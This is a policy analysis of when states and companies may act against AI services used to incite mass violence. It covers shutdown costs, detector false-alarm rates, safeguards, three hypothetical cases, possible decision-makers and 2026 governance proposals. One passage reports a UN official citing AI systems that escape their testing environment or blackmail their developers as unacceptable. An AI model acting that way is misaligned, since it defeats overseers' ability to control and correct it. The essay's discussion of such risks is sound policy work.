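Thailand's measures against Myanmar show how an intervention can harm people nearby without stopping its target. Thai authorities twice ordered cuts to internet, telephone and electricity supplies across the border, hoping to disrupt online fraud centres. According to Rosson and Anthonio, the centres switched to Starlink satellite terminals and their own generators, then sold electricity at a large markup to local residents, who were already living through a war.

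A general AI service has the same mixture of users. One person may use a chatbot to write propaganda while others use it to translate a doctor's instructions, follow the news in a language they can read, or ask whether a child's fever is dangerous. Suspending the service cuts off all of them. The propagandist is the most likely to have prepared an alternative, such as an open-weight model on his own computer, while a family that has fled with one phone is much less likely to have a substitute.

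The closest evidence comes from shutdowns of whole networks, which cause larger losses. When the authorities in the Democratic Republic of Congo shut down the internet in January 2025, during a rebel offensive on Goma, a UN humanitarian official reported that the aid response was "severely hindered". In Chad, a dispute over permit fees disrupted aid by cutting off Starlink for three days in two refugee camps that had no other internet service.

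People who lose one chatbot can often use another, which makes the loss smaller. Not everything they lose is valuable either, since chatbots make medical mistakes, and a service that spreads hatred of a minority is a poor source of news about that minority. But an intervening state cannot assume that an alternative exists in the local language. It should first ask the provider to correct the output or to disable only the function that people are misusing, for example by stopping voice cloning in one region while leaving translation running.

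### When the detector is wrong

An honest state may still act on bad evidence. Nobody can read every message on a large service, so monitors use software to flag those that seem to incite violence. Suppose they screen 10 million messages, of which one in 10,000 does so. The numbers come out as follows:

- There are 1,000 inciting messages and 9,999,000 others.
- The detector catches 95 per cent of the inciting messages, which is 950, and misses 50.
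- It wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others, which is 99,990.
- Of the 100,940 flagged messages, only 950 incite violence, or about 0.94 per cent.

The general formula is:

share of flags that are right = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the proportion of messages that incite violence, s is the proportion of those that the detector catches, and f is the proportion of harmless messages that it wrongly flags. When p is this small, the result depends mostly on f. Catching every inciting message would add only 50 correct flags. For half the flags to be correct, f would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 10,500.

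These errors could easily mislead the public. A government could truthfully announce that software had flagged about 100,000 messages on a foreign service, even though the software would have flagged about as many if nobody had incited anything. The total cannot serve as evidence of incitement until people who know the language have checked a random sample of the flagged messages.

Checking all of them, at one minute each, would take 42 people a full working week. Investigators can reduce the work by starting with a smaller group of accounts they already have reason to suspect. If one in 100 of their messages were inciting, the same detector would be right about 49 per cent of the time.

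Detectors are likely to be less reliable in languages spoken where atrocity risks are high. Researchers are still building basic tests for some of them. *A Multi-Task Benchmark for Abusive Language Detection in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) covers Tigrinya, the main language of Tigray, and *SEAHateCheck* (2026) covers Southeast Asian languages that have little training data. Abuse is also much broader than incitement, so a detector could be excellent at finding insults but poor at separating them from calls to kill.

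*Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages* (2026) shows how small the tests can be. It describes the first detector for abusive tweets that mix Wolof, Senegal's most widely spoken language, with French. Its developers trained it on nearly 145,000 tweets and tested it on just over 2,000. That is a respectable number for research, but far too few to show that a detector is safe to use on millions of messages. Even if the detector had made no false alarms on 2,000 harmless tweets, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.15 per cent. On 10 million messages, that would mean up to 15,000 false alarms, compared with at most 1,000 real cases.

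The same survey discusses a quicker method, in which software searches audio recordings for a list of words associated with hate speech. Researchers tried it in Wolof and Swahili and found it promising where training data is scarce. It could help monitors decide which recordings to listen to first. But victims describing an attack often repeat what the attackers called them, so a government that blocked every match might silence those victims.

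### Six safeguards

Each of the main safeguards addresses some of these risks and leaves others.

| Safeguard | What it requires | Risk it reduces | Risk it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent finding | Someone other than the acting state checks the evidence | Pretext and detector error | Selective use, because someone still chooses which cases to bring; delay |
| Narrow target | The measure covers named accounts, outputs or functions in a named territory | Collateral loss and the silencing of victims | Pretext, because a narrow measure can rest on a false claim |
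| Time limit | The measure ends on a fixed date unless new evidence justifies renewal | Emergency measures that become permanent | Harm before the date, and routine renewals |
| Review | The provider and users can challenge the measure | Error and excessive scope | Harm while the challenge is pending, and users who cannot reach a court |
| Publication | The acting state publishes the order, its reasons and the warnings it rejected | Hidden motives and selective use | Abuse by governments that do not fear criticism |
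| Preservation of evidence | The provider keeps the logs and anything it removes | Loss of evidence of the crimes, and false claims about the output | Misuse of a store of private conversations |

Keeping the target narrow is the most useful safeguard for civilians, and the necessity test in human rights law already requires it. It also limits what a dishonest government can gain. A false claim used to close twelve accounts does less damage than one used to shut down a whole service.

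Requiring governments to publish their orders is a necessary but weak safeguard. It lets critics challenge an order but does not make the government stop. Rosson and Anthonio found that, outside India, authorities publicly acknowledged only about a third of the internet shutdowns that accompanied protests and political instability in 2025. India's law requires publication, yet India had 65 shutdowns that year, more than any country except Myanmar.

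The evidence on how long shutdowns last is mixed. The Internet Society's *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019–2025*, which uses different methods, recorded 916 shutdowns and found that 95.4 per cent ended within 30 days. But Rosson and Anthonio found 75 that had continued from 2025 into 2026. A deadline is most useful in such cases, provided that the acting state must justify any renewal with new evidence.

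Review often comes too late for the people affected. In 2025 the court of ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, ruled that Senegal's internet shutdowns of 2023 were unlawful. The ruling may deter the next government from doing the same, but it could not undo the loss of access. A provider with good lawyers can also bring a challenge much more easily than a displaced person who has lost the service.

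Preserving evidence helps expose both the people who incited violence and any government that lied about them. The dispute over Facebook's deleted posts from Myanmar shows how hard it can be for outsiders to obtain such material. But if access were easier, a hostile government could use stored private chatbot conversations to find dissidents. The provider should keep the logs secure and release only what an investigation needs.

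Selective use is the hardest risk to reduce, because no rule can force a powerful state to act against itself or its allies. Publishing rejected warnings would at least let outsiders compare the cases where a state acted with those where it did not.

### The cost of waiting

Safeguards take time, and people may die in the meantime. Requiring a court to find genocide first would rule out nearly all timely action. *World court finds Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya population* (van den Berg and Deutsch, 2026) reports that the ruling against Myanmar was only the fourth since the Holocaust in which an international court found genocide. It came nine years after the worst of the killing. In *What the ICJ's ruling means for our understanding of genocide* (Justice in Conflict, 2026), Mark Kersten calls it a "failure of our humanity" that so many failed for so long to act to prevent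 genocide.

The ICJ took 18 days to answer Ukraine, and even a delay that short can allow many deaths. Yanagizawa-Drott's figures for RTLM imply about 50,000 deaths over roughly a hundred days, if one accepts his speculative conversion from participants to deaths. That is an average of 500 a day, or 9,000 in 18 days. Suppose that only one warning in twenty concerned a danger as great as RTLM, and that acting at once would remove that danger completely. Waiting 18 days would still lead to an average of 450 deaths per warning. For the other nineteen warnings, acting at once would deprive people of a service for 18 days without good reason.

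This calculation supports acting early, but it is based on RTLM, one of the deadliest broadcasters in history. If a dangerous chatbot had a hundredth of RTLM's effect, waiting would lead to four or five deaths per warning. Suspending a service that people relied on for medical advice during a war could cause as many deaths. Correcting the dangerous output would be much safer, since everyone else could keep using the service.

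The case for acting before the evidence is complete depends on how easily the measure can be undone. A provider can remove a filter or restore access within hours if a warning proves false, so in an emergency an independent check can follow a few days later. An air strike can't be undone, and a cyber operation may destroy data permanently, so for those measures the check has to come first, even though people may die while it is under way.

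## Which interventions would be legitimate in practice, and who should decide?

Lawyers have argued since 1999 over whether an intervention can break the law and still be right. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days that year to stop its forces attacking Kosovo's Albanian majority. The Independent International Commission on Kosovo called the campaign "illegal but legitimate" in *The Kosovo Report* (2000). The campaign was illegal because the Security Council had not approved it, but the commission thought it legitimate because diplomacy had failed and the bombing had freed most of Kosovo's people from long oppression.

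The commission did not want states to do this routinely. It proposed requirements for future cases, including severe abuses, a genuine aim to protect the victims, a method likely to end the abuses quickly, and the support of more than one state. It also wanted governments to change the rules so that law and legitimacy no longer diverged.

Its verdict faces two good objections. First, Yugoslav forces drove more than 800,000 people out of Kosovo after the bombing began, so the campaign did not protect people while it was under way. Second, a state that breaks the law for good reasons gives others an excuse to break it. Putin complained about the bombing of Belgrade in his speech announcing the invasion of Ukraine.

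The verdict offers little support for unlawful action against an AI service. The commission believed that NATO had run out of alternatives, but when a chatbot spreads incitement, somebody can usually still close an account, change a filter or block an address. A lawful act can also be illegitimate, as it would be if a permanent member of the Security Council vetoed a resolution to protect a domestic company whose service was helping to start a massacre.

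In each of the three invented cases below, observers expect killings within weeks. Each analysis covers, in order, the evidence of risk, the legal status of the content, the likely benefit of acting, the mildest measure that would work, its legal basis, and its review and end date.

### A commercial chatbot hosted in a permanent member state

The youth wing of a political party in state C pays for 60 accounts with a popular American chatbot. It uses them to write about 4,000 posts a day in a local language that urge people to attack a minority and burn its shops, and it publishes them on a social network. An election is four weeks away, and men linked to the party have begun handing out machetes.

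C's human rights commission, two embassies and a UN field office have all reported the machetes. Their reports establish the danger but not the chatbot's part in it, because outsiders can see only the posts. The company could confirm the link within hours by searching its logs for the text of those posts.

Most of the posts call for attacks on the minority rather than its destruction, so they probably fall short of incitement to genocide. But they are incitement to violence under Article 20(2) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. They also break the company's terms, which is enough reason for the company to act.

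Closing the accounts alone would do only modest good, since the youth wing could switch to another model, perhaps within a day. The logs are more valuable because the company can use them to help the social network identify the campaign's accounts and remove them together.

The mildest effective measure is therefore to close the 60 accounts, preserve the logs, share the findings with the social network and have speakers of the language test the chatbot's filters. *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (allAfrica, 2026) reports that a new brief from the UN's scientific panel on AI recommends that countries test systems in their own languages, and that models can be less safe in languages "from African languages to Caribbean creoles". Suspending the chatbot throughout C would stop few more posts and deprive everyone else of it.

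The company can do all this under its terms of service. If it refuses, C can order it to stop serving the youth wing. The US government could also put the youth wing on a sanctions list, which would make it illegal for the company to keep the group as a customer. American sanctions law exempts "informational materials", but the Treasury's usual rules limit that exemption to works that already exist, and a chatbot writes new replies on request. The US government might still be reluctant, because an agreement that AI executives signed at a meeting with President Trump in September relies mostly on companies regulating themselves, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

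The account holders should be able to appeal to the company. The company should drop any emergency filter 30 days after the election unless the danger continues.

Closing the accounts would be lawful and legitimate. If a third state ordered the company to cut off everyone in C without C's agreement, the legal basis for the order would be contested, and the order would go further than the danger required.

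Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the United States would breach its duty to prevent genocide if neither it nor the company acted, because they could disagree about whether calls to attack a minority and burn its shops show a serious risk of genocide. In Just Security's *Gambia v. Myanmar: A Landmark Judgment That Unsettles the Law of Genocide*, Cohen and Shany (2026) argue that the ICJ's new approach makes genocide hard to distinguish from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. If they are right, a lawyer for the minority could argue that the duty now arises earlier. The American government could reply that the Court had years of evidence about a completed campaign, and that six judges still dissented.

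### An anonymous group with an open-weight model

An unknown group runs an open-weight model on rented servers in state B. The group uses it to clone the voices of militia commanders and spreads the recordings through automated accounts. The recordings order listeners in state C to kill every member of a minority, and they include the names of the villages where the minority lives. B's government has ignored three warnings in ten days. C's government has asked for help.

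UN monitors confirm that armed men are gathering near the named villages, and technicians trace the recordings to B. C's account alone would not be enough, since its government might want to silence an opposition group. People who speak the language and do not work for C should listen to a sample of the recordings before anyone acts.

The recordings are direct and public calls to kill a group. Nobody knows whether the people behind them want the group destroyed, but a government does not need to establish this to try to stop the recordings.

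Taking down a server helps only until the group sets up another. Suppose the group needs *r* days to rebuild, and outsiders then need *d* days to find and stop the new server. The service is down for this share of the time:

r / (r + d)

If the group takes one day to rebuild the service and outsiders take a week to respond each time, the service is down for an eighth of the time. Wiping the group's files, so that rebuilding takes two days, raises that to 22 per cent. Responding within a day raises it to half without destroying anything. Fast detection therefore disrupts the service more than a destructive attack does, although neither removes recordings that people have already shared.

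The quickest intervention probably doesn't involve B. Small hosting firms often rent their machines or network connections from larger companies abroad, which can cut them off. In August 2019 Cloudflare, an American internet company, dropped the web forum 8chan after a man accused of killing shoppers in El Paso had apparently posted there. 8chan turned to another firm, but that firm's supplier cut it off within about a day. The forum stayed off the ordinary web for most of the next three months, partly by its owner's choice. Meanwhile, C can block the servers' addresses, social networks can remove the recordings, and any commander who did not give the order can say so on the radio.

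Companies can take these steps under their contracts, and C can act under its own law. A Security Council resolution forbidding anyone to supply the group is also realistic unless a permanent member protects B, which has no veto of its own.

If all this fails and the armed men are about to move, C could consider disabling the servers remotely. It could defend the operation as a countermeasure, citing the warnings B ignored as proof that B knew. A foreign agency that did this for C would rely on the disputed doctrine of collective countermeasures. A plea of necessity would be available only if no company could stop the recordings in time.

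The operation should leave the data intact, and it should end after 72 hours unless an independent reviewer confirms the evidence. The acting state should tell B what it has done as soon as the servers are down and explain how B can have the measure lifted.

Cutting the group off through its suppliers is lawful and legitimate. A brief operation against the servers would be legitimate as a last resort at C's request, but its legality is unsettled. An acting state would find the Kosovo verdict, "illegal but legitimate", most useful here. A British government lawyer might say that such a short interruption breaks no rule and so needs no excuse. A lawyer following the African Union's position would call it a breach of B's sovereignty, and could add that B may have no duty to C to stop private incitement.

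### A government that runs the system itself

State A's army runs a model on its own computers. It sends synthetic news reports to phones across the border in state C. The reports show massacres that never happened and urge C's majority to kill a minority before it strikes again. A's government denies any involvement.

The hard part here is proving who is responsible. C can show that the reports are circulating and that attacks have begun, but its proof against A may come from intelligence it does not want to publish. Unlike Facebook in the Myanmar case, A's army will not share its records with investigators. C should therefore show its evidence to someone who is not an ally, even if only in confidence.

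The reports call directly and publicly for killing. If the officers behind them intend to destroy the minority, A itself is breaching the Genocide Convention. Even without that intent, stirring up violence in another country breaks the rule against intervention. A 1936 League of Nations treaty goes further and requires its parties to stop broadcasts that incite people in another party's territory to acts against that party's security. But it was written for radio, and Britain and France left it in the 1980s.

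An attack on A's computers would probably bring only a short pause, since an army can replace them. But the reports must pass through C's mobile networks and foreign-owned social networks before anyone sees them. The mildest effective measure is to block them there and broadcast corrections in the border districts. C needs no special legal justification for acting on its own networks, provided it blocks only the reports and leaves the phones working.

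If that is not enough, C can take countermeasures against A, because A is itself the wrongdoer. It could first freeze A's assets and later disable the machines that send the reports. A cyber operation has a stronger legal basis here than against the anonymous group, but it is also more dangerous, because A has an army and may retaliate. Bombing the computers would be unlawful unless A had also launched an armed attack. The ICJ held in the Nicaragua case that even supplying weapons to rebels is not an armed attack, so incitement alone can't be one.

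C's countermeasures must end when A stops. C should invite an independent body to review the evidence against A, because it would otherwise be judging its own case. If that body finds the evidence inadequate, C should lift the measures.

Blocking the reports and freezing A's assets would be lawful and legitimate. A cyber operation by C would probably be lawful too, but C should attempt it only if the reports are still getting through and people are acting on them. Lawyers would disagree most about whether C's allies could join in. Those who think incitement to genocide wrongs every state would let the allies act in their own right, while stricter lawyers would limit them to lawful pressure, such as trade restrictions that break no treaty.

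### Six possible decision-makers

In all three cases, someone has to judge the evidence, choose a measure and decide when it ends. No existing body is good at every one of these tasks.

| Decision-maker | Speed | Mandate | Exposure to capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council | Days, if the permanent members agree | Can bind every state | Very high: one veto is enough |
| General Assembly | Days, in an emergency session | Can recommend measures and create investigations | Moderate: no veto, but governments vote in blocs |
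| ICJ, through provisional measures | From one day to more than two months | Can bind the states in a case, but not companies | Low, though many host states have not accepted its jurisdiction |
| Regional bodies | From days to never | Can bind their members, within their treaties | High where leaders protect one another |
| UN Office on Genocide Prevention | Days | Can warn and advise | Moderate: it depends on the Secretary-General |
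| Standing panel | Hours or days, if states design it well | Could make findings of fact | Depends on who appoints and pays its members |

The General Assembly can act quickly. In 2022 it condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine, by 141 votes to five, six days after the invasion began. Russia ignored the resolution, which was not legally binding. The Assembly can more usefully create investigative bodies, which no permanent member of the Security Council can veto. It set one up for Syria in 2016 despite Russian opposition.

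The ICJ is the least political of the six. The Gambia applied to the Court on 11 November 2019 (Pronti 2026, *The Gambia v. Myanmar*), and the Court issued its emergency order 73 days later, on 23 January 2020. It can move much faster. In March 1999 it ordered the United States to try to stop the execution of a German citizen in Arizona, one day after Germany applied. Arizona executed him anyway, and the Court ruled in 2001 that such orders are binding.

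Compliance is also a weakness of the Court's later orders. The Gambia accused Myanmar of a "blatant breach" of the 2020 order, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect. AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026) reports that Myanmar's government called the final judgment unfair and a "great disappointment". The judgment requires Myanmar to let refugees return safely and to pay compensation, according to *THE COURT FINALLY SAID THE WORD* (Amos, 2026). These remedies matter to the survivors, but an order issued during a crisis has to prevent the killing.

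An ICJ order would be most useful against a host state that wants to be seen obeying the law. It could require the government to investigate a service and have its provider preserve the logs. It would do little about the anonymous group if B had not accepted the Court's jurisdiction.

Regional bodies differ too much to judge as a group. The EU banned RT within days but could bind only companies that served people in the EU. The African Union has the clearest power to intervene against atrocity crimes but has never used it. A regional body is most useful when both the affected state and the host state belong to it, as B and C might.

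The UN's genocide prevention office knows the countries at risk better than any AI regulator. Its mandate, which dates from 2004, is to collect information and warn the Secretary-General and, through him, the Security Council. It has no power to give orders, so it cannot make a company open its logs. Its warnings also pass through a Secretary-General who needs the permanent members' support to win a second term.

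### What a standing panel could add

A standing panel could fill a narrow but important gap. Providers, host states and affected states can already take most of the useful measures, but they lack a quick and credible way to determine whether the danger is real and whether the AI system is contributing to it.

The UN's existing expert body on AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel, would be a poor choice for this job. According to UN India, the panel has 40 members from different regions and disciplines and aims to replace hype and fear with shared evidence. A group that large, set up to assess a whole technology, is unlikely to be able to rule within a day on recordings from one border district.

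A better panel would draw three or four people for each case from a standing list, including an analyst of the country, a speaker of the language and a specialist in tracing AI output. It would accept warnings from anyone, especially the threatened minority, and publish its findings within 72 hours. It would also have to publish the warnings it rejected. The UN's regular budget should fund it, because a panel that relied on AI companies for money could not credibly clear one of them.

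The panel should only make findings of fact. If it could also order a shutdown, governments would fight much harder over who sits on it, and few host states would agree to it. The panel could check the facts after a reversible measure, but should do so before a disabling operation abroad. A finding would make a false pretext much harder to sustain, though it would not make the operation lawful.

The General Assembly could create such a panel without the Security Council, but it could not force companies to open their logs, so the panel would depend on voluntary cooperation unless host states changed their laws. This dependence is a serious limitation in the first case and a smaller one in the second, where the recordings are public. In the third case, A's army would refuse to cooperate even if the law required it to.

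### How far the 2026 proposals go

At the end of a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026, Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent oversight of advanced models, according to allAfrica. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wants governments to develop it within a year and to be more open about serious incidents and near misses.

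Guterres addressed incitement more directly the next day, when he told the Security Council that technology companies should detect disinformation campaigns that "spread falsehoods and incite violence", in the words of Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Such detection would help with the youth wing's accounts. But he was asking companies to act, and neither speech, as reported, proposed a power to act against a service when a company or host state refuses. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to negotiate the framework.

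At the same summit, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, endorsed a more practical measure: a "kill switch" that would let her government cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. She was answering an interviewer's question about an AI agent hacking a bank, and said the switch had to be "a condition of the sale". Such a contract would also give a small affected state a way to put pressure on a provider that ignored its warnings. But a government behind the violence could use the same switch to silence its victims. The contract should therefore let the government suspend its own use of a model freely, but require an independent check before it cuts off the public.

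The Paris Call, which French president Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November, is more specific. The version in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including Canada, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. The United States and China are not listed. By the Bridgetown summit, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

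Three of its commitments bear on incitement, although it never mentions the subject. Developers promise mechanisms to shut down models "within their control", which would cover the American chatbot but not a copy that the anonymous group had downloaded. The signatories recognise the value of sharing information about "material precursor signals of serious harm", a phrase broad enough to include a warning of massacre. Governments also recognise that laws should clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage, including harm across borders.

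None of this obliges a developer to use its shutdown mechanism when somebody else asks. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says the Call lacks teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). That criticism is fair on incitement, because the only dangers the Call names are cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control over AI. A company could comply fully with the Call while ignoring a warning from C.

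Volker Türk (2026), the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, had already called for red lines on AI in *HRC63*, his speech to the Human Rights Council on 7 September. He wanted the countries that host AI and those in its supply chains to agree on them, with independent verification. Those are the right countries to ask because they control the companies, servers and chips that an affected state cannot reach. But his examples of unacceptable AI were systems that escape their testing environment or blackmail their developers, not systems that incite atrocities.

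Elsewhere in the speech, Türk promised to strengthen his office's ability to spot tensions "before they erupt in violence". He also warned that politicians and the media were portraying minorities as a collective threat, and that in some countries this had led to attacks on entire communities. He did not connect these warnings with his red lines on AI. Host states could make that connection by agreeing that no provider may keep serving an account after receiving credible evidence that its user is organising attacks on a population.

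The easiest change would be to add incitement to atrocity crimes to the incidents that the Paris signatories report to one another. This would need no treaty, and several of the companies already publish reports on misuse. It would be most useful against the youth wing, because the next provider it turned to would be warned before the wing used its system to write a post. It would help less against the anonymous group, which could download another model, or a state's army, which would have no provider to report it.
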